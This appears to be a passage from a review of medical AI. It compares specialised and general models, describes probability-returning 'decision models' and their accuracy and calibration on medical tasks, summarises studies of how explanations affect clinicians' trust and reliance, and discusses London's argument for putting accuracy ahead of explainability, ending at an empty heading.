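Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models on Unseen Medical Data*. They chose tests that the medical models had probably not seen in training, including published case challenges, summaries and clinical coding. OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model based on Llama 3, solved 30 percent of the cases from one journal, while the general Llama 3 of the same size solved 64.3 percent. On another journal's cases, the 70-billion-parameter versions were about level, with the medical model at 66.4 percent and the general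 one at 65 percent. The medical models did worst on tasks that depended less on medical knowledge, possibly because narrow training had weakened their general abilities.

The two models in each pair are the same size, which is not true of most comparisons. A pair fully isolates the effect of specialisation only if the medical model started from the same instruction-tuned version it is compared with, which TxGemma and Centaur did not. The studies by Jeong, Dorfner and their colleagues also date from 2024, and developers have since changed their methods, for instance by adding reinforcement learning.

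The newer results are less well controlled. General models consistently beat medical ones on LiveMedBench, and Yan and colleagues suggest that this is because the general models are larger. That is plausible for GPT-5.2, but size cannot explain why MedGemma 27B scored 5.9 percent when Qwen3-14B, a general model with about half as many parameters, scored 15.4 percent. The cause could be MedGemma's medical training, the Gemma model it was built on, or replies that leave out what the scoring criteria reward. Testing the original Gemma would help to separate these explanations.

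MedGemma's examination results have the same limitation. They show that a small medical model can match much larger general ones on multiple-choice questions, but not how much of that performance came from the medical training or whether the training made MedGemma worse at anything else.

The benefit of specialisation is clearest where general models have had little relevant training. Yang and colleagues collected published results for specialised models and compared them with the best of four general decision models, none of which had been trained on the task. The first two rows give accuracy, the third gives balanced accuracy (the average of each category's accuracy), and the rest give AUROC.

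| Task | Best general decision model | Specialised model | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer stage from a written report | 0.78 | 0.67 | not reported |
| Emergency triage | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Type of skin lesion from a photograph | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Pulmonary embolism on CT | 0.58 | 0.93 | not reported |
| Prostate cancer on MRI | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The general models matched or beat the best published result on 13 of 26 text tasks but only 8 of 35 imaging tasks. The published results sometimes used a different sample of the same dataset, so small differences mean little, but the gap on scans is far too large for that to matter. A hospital that wants to detect blood clots on CT has good reason to use a specialised image model, even if the model cannot converse or explain its findings.

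### Decision models

Decision models are designed to return a probability for each permitted answer instead of text. The user supplies a question, the permitted answers, and a report, an image or both. Their developers also call them System 1 models, after the psychological theory that separates fast, intuitive judgement from slow reasoning.

TypeSafe AI released one of the first, Jev, in September 2026. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), it accepts three main types of question, which ask for the probability that a statement is true, a choice among named options, or a rating on a described scale. A hospital could send Jev an emergency note and ask whether the patient has chest pain, which of five levels of urgency applies, and how severe the symptoms are. Jev evaluates the questions independently and in parallel. TypeSafe trains it to give well-calibrated probabilities.

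OpenAI's Decisions API, a service that other software can call, followed on 6 October and uses the same three types. When Willison (2026), in *Release*, gave it a photograph of two pelicans and asked whether the image contained any mammals, it returned a probability of 0.0. OpenAI charges 10 cents per million tokens of input and nothing for output. Cloudflare's Clef comes in two sizes, with 27 billion and 9.5 billion parameters. Anyone can download its weights, so a hospital can run it without sending patient data elsewhere.

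This design prevents some failures to follow instructions, because a model that can return only probabilities for permitted answers cannot exceed a word limit or reply in the wrong language. But it also cannot follow an instruction to explain, summarise or question the patient before answering. It can refuse to answer, as OpenAI's model did for 1.3 percent of the questions in Yang and colleagues' medical tests.

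### Accuracy across 86 medical tasks

Those tests covered 86 tasks, 179,111 cases and 20 languages. Yang and colleagues tested Jev, both sizes of Clef and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, giving the models no solved examples or further training. They sorted the tasks into six groups. For each group, the table gives the average of the highest scores on each task.

| Group | Example | AUROC | Balanced accuracy above chance |
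|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | Licensing questions | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Understanding text | Findings stated in a report | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Clinical judgement from text | Emergency triage | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Image perception | Which body part an X-ray shows | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Findings in flat images | Pneumonia on an X-ray | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Findings in volumetric scans | Blood clots on CT | 0.69 | 0.20 |

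The last column adjusts for guessing. With k options and a balanced accuracy of B, it is

(B − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. On a question with five options, a balanced accuracy of 0.53 becomes 0.33 / 0.8, or 0.41. Picking the best of four models after seeing the results flatters the scores, but only slightly, since Jev alone reaches an AUROC of 0.93 on medical knowledge and 0.68 on volumetric scans.

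An examination score would have been a poor guide to what these models can do. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.99 on MedQA, but none exceeded 0.54 on blood clots in the lungs. Yang and colleagues also gave the models the same 1,089 examination questions in several languages. The smaller Clef answered 93 percent correctly in English and 54 percent in Yoruba.

The models are weak on scans partly because they don't see the whole scan. They accept at most four images per request and no 3D volumes, so Yang and colleagues sent CT and MRI scans as single slices taken every 3 to 10 millimetres, and a small clot or fracture can lie between two slices.

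In triage, the relevant information was in the text, but the best decision model assigned the right level of urgency to 56 percent of patients, compared with 85 percent for nurses. A simple points-based scorecard also beat the decision models at judging whether a genetic variant causes disease, with an accuracy of 0.95 against 0.73. However, the scorecard had the advantage of using evidence that an expert panel had already graded.

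### What the missing words cost

Yang and colleagues compared three of the decision models with generative models of the same family on the same cases from 32 tasks. The generative models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an answer. Their balanced accuracy was higher than the decision models' by 3.3 points for the larger Clef, 4.3 for GPT-6 Luna and 4.8 for the smaller Clef. The generative models took 4.8 to 30.3 seconds per request, 11 to 76 times as long as the decision models, which took 0.34 to 0.44 seconds.

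A decision model is faster than a language model because it runs its network only once. A language model has to run its whole network once for each token it writes, so 500 tokens of reasoning take 500 runs.

In this comparison, accuracy could have fallen because the models stopped reasoning or because they were trained for decisions. A further test on 20 tasks separates the two explanations. Yang and colleagues took the Qwen models on which Clef is based and read their probabilities for the permitted answers directly, before the models wrote anything. Neither size of Clef differed significantly in accuracy from its base model tested this way, and each scored higher than its base model on more tasks than it scored lower. Turning a language model into a decision model therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy, and the drop of 3 to 5 points came mainly from the missing reasoning.

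The training improved the probabilities. Yang and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error, which groups answers by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the share that were right, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers a probability of 0.9, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers a probability of 0.6, of which 24 are right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The median error was 0.07 for the larger Clef and 0.13 for its base model, and 0.12 for the smaller Clef and 0.20 for its base model. A developer who gives up text output gains speed and more trustworthy probabilities but loses a few points of accuracy.

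That loss of accuracy varies greatly between tasks. Each pair of figures below gives the decision model's balanced accuracy first, then the generative model's.

| Task | Clef, larger | Clef, smaller | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing questions | 0.84, 0.92 | 0.72, 0.92 | 0.90, 0.97 |
| Emergency triage | 0.52, 0.54 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.53, 0.56 |
| Genetic variants | 0.39, 0.72 | 0.34, 0.64 | 0.85, 0.82 |
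| Suicide risk from online posts | 0.48, 0.62 | 0.28, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.61 |
| Findings on chest X-rays | 0.62, 0.60 | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.67, 0.65 |

These figures come from 100 cases per task, or 50 for the larger Clef, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance. Reasoning helped little with images, which fits the Med-R1 finding that a model trained to answer medical image questions without reasoning was more accurate than one trained to reason.

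Yang and colleagues propose that decision models are weak at clinical judgement because they cannot weigh several findings step by step. On five tasks of this kind, Clef's generative counterparts were 11 and 15 points more accurate. But for the larger Clef, more than half of that gain comes from genetic variants alone, and all three generative models gained 3 points or less on triage. Solved cases seem to matter more for triage. In published results on the same data, a small Llama model reached 65 percent after fine-tuning, and GPT-4o reached 72 percent with 40 similar solved cases in its prompt.

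Yang and colleagues cite a report on CS1-4B, a specialised decision model with 4 billion parameters, trained on the records of 3.6 million patients from one health system. CS1-4B beat open decision models of up to 27 billion parameters on 13 of 14 tasks. The test patients came from the same health system, so its advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

### Leaving the uncertain cases to a clinician

If a model's probabilities are reliable, a hospital can use the model for some cases and send the rest to a clinician. When Yang and colleagues withheld the less confident half of each model's answers, accuracy on text tasks rose from 0.76–0.83 to 0.96–0.99.

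Suppose a model is right on 80 percent of 1,000 reports, and on 97 percent of the 500 about which it is most confident. Overall accuracy is the average of the two halves:

0.80 = 0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × d

so its accuracy on the other half, d, is 0.63. The confident half contains 15 of the model's 200 errors and the other half contains 185. If a clinician reads the uncertain half and gets 95 percent right, the hospital makes 15 + 25 = 40 errors in 1,000 reports, compared with 200 for the model alone. A clinician who read all 1,000 with the same accuracy would make 50. The division of labour then halves the clinician's work and slightly reduces the number of errors. However, the cases that are hard for the model may also be hard for the clinician. If the clinician gets only 85 percent of the uncertain half right, the total rises to 90 errors.

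Choosing the more confident half of the answers only requires the model to rank them well by how likely they are to be correct. Calibration matters when a hospital sets a fixed rule, such as accepting any answer with a probability of at least 0.95. If the model is badly calibrated, the accepted answers might be right only 80 percent of the time.

The gain in accuracy may be smaller in a hospital that uses a model for a single task. The text tasks range from simple questions about reports to triage. If Yang and colleagues ranked the answers from all of them together, the confident half would come mostly from the easy tasks, which would explain part of the gain. A hospital would have to measure the effect on its own cases before deciding how many to hand over.

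Generative models can also put their confidence into words, but in earlier studies that Yang and colleagues cite, this stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A decision model's number is more useful for sorting cases, though it does not show the clinician what made a case uncertain.

On images, accuracy was between 0.66 and 0.70, and withholding half of the answers raised it only to between 0.79 and 0.91. GPT-6 Luna Decisions was overconfident on images, where only about 80 percent of its most confident answers were right.

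## How losing explanation or control affects trust and use

A hospital that leaves only the uncertain cases to clinicians still needs its staff to notice when a confident answer is wrong. Researchers who study whether explanations help have measured which system people prefer, how much they trust a system, how often they follow its advice (reliance), and how many of their final decisions are right. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), for example, assessed trust, reliance and performance separately when ten sonographers used a model that estimates the age of a fetus.

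Trust in a model and use of it can change independently. A doctor may trust a model more because it gives reasons, yet make the same decisions as before. A patient may want an explanation, but not if it makes the diagnosis less accurate. People who follow a model more closely usually decide better when it is right and worse when it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one.

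### What two citizens' juries chose

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries that spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes them less accurate. One jury sat in Manchester and the other in Coventry, each with 18 members of the British public. The 36 jurors were broadly similar to the population of England. They questioned expert witnesses, discussed the evidence in small groups and voted anonymously.

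The jurors chose between three systems in four scenarios: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and judging which offenders are likely to reoffend. The last four columns give the number of votes.

| System | Accuracy | Explanation | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, expert system | Below human experts | Full reasoning | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
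| B, random forest | Equal to experts | Which factors matter, but not how | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C, deep learning | Above experts | None | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

The most accurate system won 86 percent of jurors' votes for stroke and 92 percent for kidney transplants, but only 25 percent for recruitment and 22 percent for criminal justice. Jurors thought patients mainly needed the right decision. One group compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where the winner doesn't need to know the order the balls came up. But a rejected job applicant could use an explanation to do better next time. Jurors also worried more about biased data outside medicine, and some doubted that AI could judge who would reoffend.

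Thirteen jurors said it was at least fairly important for a transplant patient to receive an explanation, but only three voted for a system that would give even a partial one. At least ten jurors therefore valued an explanation but still chose a more accurate system without one. In a survey cited by van der Veer and colleagues, Diprose and colleagues found that 88 percent of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but they did not ask the physicians to accept lower accuracy in return.

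The juries' preferences may depend on how the organisers set up the choice. The organisers picked accuracy levels that made the options clearly different, rather than levels measured in real systems. On medical data in tables, a readable model may be almost as accurate as an opaque one, so choosing it would lose little accuracy. Some of the difference between medicine and other fields may also come from the witnesses. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, while in the other scenarios they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruitment staff. The two cities also voted differently on recruitment, with Manchester split evenly between the three systems and 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors choosing system B.

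### A survey that ranked explanation higher

Haggenmüller and colleagues surveyed 178 patients and 115 dermatologists about skin cancer diagnosis, and the results seem to contradict the juries. Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, report that explainability had a weight of 26.6 percent in patients' choices and accuracy 20.6 percent. For dermatologists, accuracy had a weight of about 33 percent and explainability about 20 percent.

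These figures are not shares of people who preferred one thing to the other. They come from a conjoint analysis, in which people choose repeatedly between imaginary systems that differ in several features at once. A statistical model then estimates how much each option adds to a system's appeal. The weight of a feature is usually

weight = (value of its best option − value of its worst option) / sum of these differences over all features

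Patients compared five features, so the average weight was 20 percent, and accuracy's weight was close to that. A feature's weight also depends on how far apart the researchers set its best and worst options. If they had set the accuracy options far enough apart to double the difference in their value to patients, accuracy's weight would have risen to 34 percent (41.2 / 120.6) and explainability's would have fallen to 22 percent, even with patients' preferences unchanged.

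The survey described accuracy only as worse than, equal to or better than the average dermatologist's, without saying by how much. The worst option for explainability was a model that gave no reasons and had not been shown in a clinical trial to look at biologically relevant parts of the skin. Patients may have avoided that option because they doubted its reliability, so part of the weight they gave to explanation may reflect a concern about accuracy.

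Hekler and Buettner point out that the jurors had to choose explicitly between accuracy and explanation. The jurors were given only fixed options, in which more of one always meant less of the other. The survey also made people choose between systems, but its features could vary separately, so a system could be both accurate and explainable.

This difference alone does not explain the result, because someone with the survey's average weights would still choose system A over system C. Improving the explanation from worst to best would be worth 26.6 to them, while the same improvement in accuracy would be worth only 20.6. They would choose C if the difference in accuracy mattered about 30 percent more to them. The possibility of dying from a missed stroke could easily have that effect, as could five days of evidence. The two groups also differed, since many of the survey's patients had already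 had melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, while the jurors represented the general public.

The survey also found firm objections that an average weight does not show. About 42 percent of the patients would not accept a system if neither they nor their doctor could follow its assessment. The jury ballot, by contrast, did not let jurors reject all three systems. Benda and colleagues, cited by Hekler and Buettner, found that 76.6 percent of participants were uncomfortable with an unexplainable system that was 90 percent accurate, and 57.8 percent were still uncomfortable with one that was more than 98 percent accurate.

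### Clinicians and a biased model

People may prefer explanations that don't improve their decisions. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a bad model, in an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0 percent.

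Each clinician then assessed three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of them also saw a heat map with each prediction. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that this model's heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. A clinician who understood the map therefore had good reason to distrust the prediction. The table shows how accuracy changed from the 73.0 percent baseline, in percentage points.

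| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw the heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2. The heat maps may have improved accuracy somewhat or slightly reduced it. Even a 7.2-point improvement would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

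Jabbour has suggested that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it is supposed to communicate. A heat map only highlights an area, so if the model has confused age with disease, the clinician has to notice that the area is irrelevant and then infer that the prediction is unreliable.

### Written rationales in skin diagnosis

An explanation in plain language is easier to follow than a heat map, but it can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 623 people without medical training and 153 primary care physicians. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*.

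Each lay participant looked at 12 photographs of marks on skin and decided whether each mark was melanoma or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that an image classifier's predictions were right for ten and wrong for two. Every participant saw the predictions with the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a rationale by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. GPT-4V was explaining another model's prediction, so its text could describe the skin but not how the classifier had reached its answer.

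The table gives the change in participants' accuracy after they saw the AI's advice, in percentage points.

| Advice | Model right | Model wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written rationales produced both the largest gain and the most over-reliance. These results are compatible because the model was right five times as often as it was wrong:

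(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 = 7.7

If the effects stayed the same for other models, written rationales would help more than predictions alone as long as the model was right more than about 58 percent of the time. A study that reports only average accuracy can therefore miss an increase in over-reliance. The average also treats all errors alike, although a missed melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary visit to a doctor. Most of the improvement in this study came from recognising harmless moles.

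Participants did not seem to judge the quality of the rationales well. When the prediction was right, written rationales helped more than heat maps or similar images, particularly when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. When the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's irregular shape and colour in terms that fitted melanoma. The mole partly had these features, so the text sounded reasonable to someone who could not tell how much the features mattered. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have made GPT-4V sound more confident.

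The physicians had a harder task because they had to name the disease themselves. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5 percent of cases. AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The improvement was smallest with written rationales (17.7 points, compared with about 26 for the prediction alone), but this difference could be due to chance. Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected them from being misled.

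The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The physicians were right only 11.5 percent of the time to begin with, so wrong advice could not have lowered their scores by much. Xu and colleagues also compared them with 320 medical students on the same task. The study classed participants as "deferential" if they were never right when the model was wrong, and found more such participants among the students. But someone who cannot recognise a disease also meets that definition, even if they ignore the model.

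Under-reliance was clearer among the physicians. The model was right in about 79 percent of cases, but even with its advice, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 33 percent. So in more than half of the cases where the model was right, they did not put the correct disease first. The correct disease was among their top three diagnoses in about 60 percent of cases, so they often listed it second or third.

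Xu and colleagues also varied whether people saw the AI's advice before or after making their own diagnosis. Among physicians who received written rationales, the share classed as deferential was 19 points higher when the advice came first. But across all forms of advice, the order made no measurable difference to final accuracy.

### The average effect of explanations

Other experiments also found that trust can rise without a comparable gain in accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that dermatologists had significantly more trust in AI that explained its output than in AI that did not, and significantly more confidence in their own diagnoses when using it. In one of the stronger studies in the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain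 scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent without AI, 87.7 percent with AI predictions and 88.5 percent when they also saw heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines results from 27 articles on classification tasks in medicine and other fields. To compare different tasks, Haag used the standardised mean difference, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People given AI predictions and explanations did better than people without help by 0.52, and better than people given only the predictions by 0.09 (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

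If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.52 means that a random person with explained AI advice would outscore a random person without help about 64 percent of the time. A difference of 0.09 means that someone who also saw explanations would outscore someone who saw only predictions about 52.5 percent of the time. Most of the benefit therefore came from the predictions.

The true effect may be even smaller than 0.09. It was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, such as those with poorly documented random assignment, and 0.11 in studies with some concerns about bias. In the most reliable studies it was 0.05, which could be due to chance. Haag found no clear difference between explanations that list the important inputs, show similar cases or describe what would change the prediction.

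The average effect of explanations can be small even when some work well and others do harm. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports an improvement in dermatologists' diagnoses. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, some people who, like the AI, had been wrong switched to the correct answer after seeing the AI's explanation for its wrong answer. An explanation can therefore help a user find an error even when the prediction is misleading.

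A study can detect over-reliance only if it includes wrong predictions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that made clinicians agree more often also made them more accurate. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study with both correct and incorrect recommendations, in which explanations helped clinicians accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. But the review also found cases of over-reliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

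### How many errors users must catch

If a model that explains its answers is less accurate, its users have to make up the difference by correcting its errors. Suppose an opaque model is right 90 percent of the time and its users always accept its answers, so 90 percent of their decisions are right. Another model explains its answers but is right only 87 percent of the time. Its users wrongly reject 3 percent of its correct answers and make the wrong decision in those cases. The correct answers they accept make up

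0.87 × 0.97 = 0.844

of all decisions. To reach 90 percent, the users need another 5.6 points, which must come from the 13 percent of cases where the model is wrong:

0.056 / 0.13 = 0.43

They therefore have to catch and correct about 43 percent of the model's errors to break even. In general, if the opaque model has accuracy a, the explaining model has accuracy b, and users wrongly reject a share r of its correct answers, the share of errors they must correct is

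c = [a − b(1 − r)] / (1 − b)

The table keeps the opaque model at 90 percent.

| Accuracy of explaining model | Correct answers wrongly rejected | Errors that users must correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 27% |
| 87% | 0% | 23% |
| 87% | 3% | 43% |
| 87% | 10% | 90% |
| 80% | 3% | 62% |

An explanation can make users' final answers less accurate even if the model loses no accuracy. In the first row, both models are right 90 percent of the time, but users who wrongly reject 3 percent of the correct answers must correct 27 percent of the errors to compensate. If users of the 87 percent model reject more than 11.5 percent of its correct answers, they cannot reach 90 percent accuracy even by correcting every error.

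These figures favour explanations in one respect, because they assume that users of the opaque model never catch an error. If those users corrected 20 percent of its errors without rejecting any correct answers, their decisions would be 92 percent accurate, and users of the explaining model would have to correct 59 percent of its errors to match them. The calculation also treats every error as equally harmful. A hospital screening for cancer might accept several false alarms to avoid missing one tumour, so explanations that helped doctors find tumours the model had missed could be worth having even if the doctors corrected a smaller share of its errors overall.

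In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, heat maps recovered about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost when using the biased model. This estimate is very uncertain and is not a rate of correction, but it suggests that users would find it hard to correct 43 percent of errors with explanations of that kind. They might manage it with better explanations or more knowledge of the task.

### Use in clinical work

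Clinicians do not always use the advice they receive. Hospitals have long had software that prints an interpretation on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 23 UK clinicians about this software. Most distrusted it, and one called it "wildly inaccurate". Some had learned in training to ignore its interpretations. A few still used them, but mainly to check a conclusion they had already reached.

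Most of the clinicians did not mind whether a future system could explain itself, as long as it was highly accurate. One who worked in emergency medicine said, "I actually want to know less", because staff already had too much to deal with. Others thought explanations would help them learn a model's weaknesses or reassure patients. The clinicians had not used such systems, so their opinions are closer to the jurors' votes than to evidence of behaviour. The researchers were developing their own explainable ECG system and showed examples of it during the interviews.

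Some systems are widely used without explanations. Hekler and Buettner give the example of LumineticsCore, which screens photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and operates at more than 1,000 sites in the US. Other systems have struggled for reasons unrelated to explanation. Google's system for detecting the same damage was accurate in validation studies, but poor images, unreliable internet connections and poor fit with clinic routines caused problems in practice. Epic's sepsis model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, performed poorly outside its original setting and produced so many alerts that staff grew tired of them.

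There is less direct evidence about models that do not follow instructions. The experiments described above varied the explanations, but none tested what happens when a model ignores a required format, cannot answer a follow-up question or cannot be corrected. The interviews and field reports only suggest possible consequences.

An accurate answer in the wrong format can create extra work. Suppose a hospital's software expects an urgency level from 1 to 5, but in 10 of 200 daily cases the model writes a paragraph instead. Someone then has to read those replies and enter the levels by hand. Hekler and Buettner cite evidence that physicians tend to reject systems that require duplicate data entry, however well they perform technically. A decision model would avoid this particular problem.

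One junior doctor's experience shows why follow-up questions matter. An ECG monitor displayed "STEMI", a serious type of heart attack, but the doctor saw no sign of it in the recording and was terrified. The doctor needed to know which part of the recording had triggered the warning. Many of the clinicians liked displays that highlight the relevant part, which would answer that question without a conversation. It is less clear whether a conversational model would do better. Xu and colleagues gave participants one fixed rationale for each image, so their results don't show whether asking questions would have exposed the errors or made the wrong answers more persuasive.

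A model's output is hardest to correct when the clinician has information that the model does not have. The interviewees complained that ECG software lacks the wider context of the patient's case. A doctor who cannot add that context and get a new prediction can only accept the output or ignore it. Several clinicians wanted to be able to turn AI assistance on and off and to keep access to the original recording, so that the software could not obscure anything important.

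Clinicians also need skill to correct a model. Some interviewees feared that doctors who receive a ready-made diagnosis will stop practising interpretation, while others thought a system that highlights the relevant features could help train them. If doctors lose the skill, they will catch fewer errors, and a model that explains its answers will need to be more accurate to do as well as one that doesn't.

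## Whether accuracy should come before explanation in medicine

Experiments can measure how explanations affect clinicians' decisions, but they can't determine how many extra errors a hospital should accept to get those explanations. In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued that it should accept none unless the explanations benefit patients enough to make up for the harm. Much of the later debate responds to this argument.

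### London's three premises

London's first premise is that medicine already relies on things nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in a drug trial, doctors also estimate how much that matters, and often cannot explain how they reached the estimate. Medical theory is much less complete than the physics that lets a structural engineer explain why a bridge will stand.

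The second premise is that tested results deserve more trust than the theories behind them, because a convincing explanation can keep a harmful treatment in use. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible, believing that this made cancer less likely to return, until trials showed the theory was wrong. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. In a trial with people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took beta-carotene and retinol had more lung cancer and more deaths than those who did not.

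The third premise is that less accurate models lead to deaths through missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. London argues that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless they bring patients some benefit that offsets these harms.

London calls for more than a high test score. Regulators should limit each model to the tasks it has been tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular diseases. Developers should test it on data from varied settings and then in trials against usual care, and hospitals should keep checking it afterwards.

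London also reads the pneumonia case this way. In his view, the danger came from using a model that predicted deaths under usual care to decide whom to admit, a use nobody had tested, and whether the model was readable didn't matter. But someone first has to notice the mismatch, and in that project people noticed it by reading a model they could understand.

### Explanations for individual patients

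Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, based on the weakness of the explanations themselves. They argue that current methods for explaining decisions about individual patients are unlikely to earn clinicians' trust, make those decisions transparent or reduce bias, as supporters hope they will. They would rely instead on rigorous testing, and they caution against making explanation a requirement.

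Heat maps mark an area of an image without showing how the network used it, and they may mark the wrong area. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on chest X-rays. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* adds that post hoc explanations can be unstable and have had too little clinical testing.

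These findings count against explanations added to an opaque model, but not against a model a person can read, so they give a hospital no reason to choose an opaque model when a readable one is about as accurate. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanation methods against such criticism but acknowledge doubts about their reliability. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* suggests testing these methods by giving people the same predictions with and without explanations and counting how often they catch errors. This test holds explanations to the standard that London sets for models.

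### Whether a model can be tested like a drug

Good results in one hospital are weaker evidence about the next for a model than for a drug such as aspirin. Aspirin is the same molecule everywhere, but a model's inputs change with the scanner, the record system and the patients, and its developer may update the model itself. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity is a problem to the extent that it undermines two aims: models that work in new settings, and good joint decisions by clinicians and machines. Someone who can see that a model relies on the word "portable" can predict that it will fail elsewhere.

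London's answer is to test the model in each setting, but this is hard when a disease is rare. Suppose six in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer. A hospital that tries a model on 5,000 mammograms will see about 30 cancers. If the model finds 27 of them, its estimated sensitivity (the share of cancers it finds) is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 74 to 97 percent, so the hospital cannot tell whether the model is excellent or mediocre.

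If the hospital has old mammograms from 300 women who turned out to have cancer, and the model detects cancer in 270 of them, the interval narrows to between 86 and 93 percent. But old images cannot show how well the model will work when the hospital buys a new scanner, so the testing has to continue.

The comparison with drugs also holds only if someone has measured the benefit to patients. Drug trials usually measure whether patients get better, while most tests of models measure only whether predictions match known answers. London accepts this and asks for trials that measure outcomes patients care about. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that such trials are rare, at least for language models. By London's standard, hospitals should not yet trust most of these models, whether or not they provide explanations.

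### Grounds for disagreeing with a model

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, suggest that if AI becomes more accurate than doctors, doctors will have a professional duty, other things being equal, to follow it. Suppose a model is right in 90 percent of yes/no cases and a doctor in 80 percent, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 26 percent of cases:

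model right, doctor wrong = 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

model wrong, doctor right = 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

The model is right in 69 percent of these disagreements (0.18 / 0.26). A doctor with no other information should always defer to the model, and will then be wrong in the other 31 percent. An explanation is useful if it helps the doctor recognise those cases, for instance by showing that the model has mistaken an old scar for a tumour.

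Explanations have not done this reliably, as the experiments with chest X-rays and skin photographs showed. Doctors can have other grounds for disagreeing with a model. A well-calibrated probability of 55 percent is easier to overrule than one of 99 percent. A list of the model's inputs may show that it had no information about a patient's operation last week, even if nobody can explain how it used the information it had.

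Still, London's third premise has a gap, because doctors using a less accurate model may catch enough of its errors to make better decisions than doctors using a more accurate one. A trial therefore has to compare doctors using one model with doctors using the other.

### Example: screening mammograms

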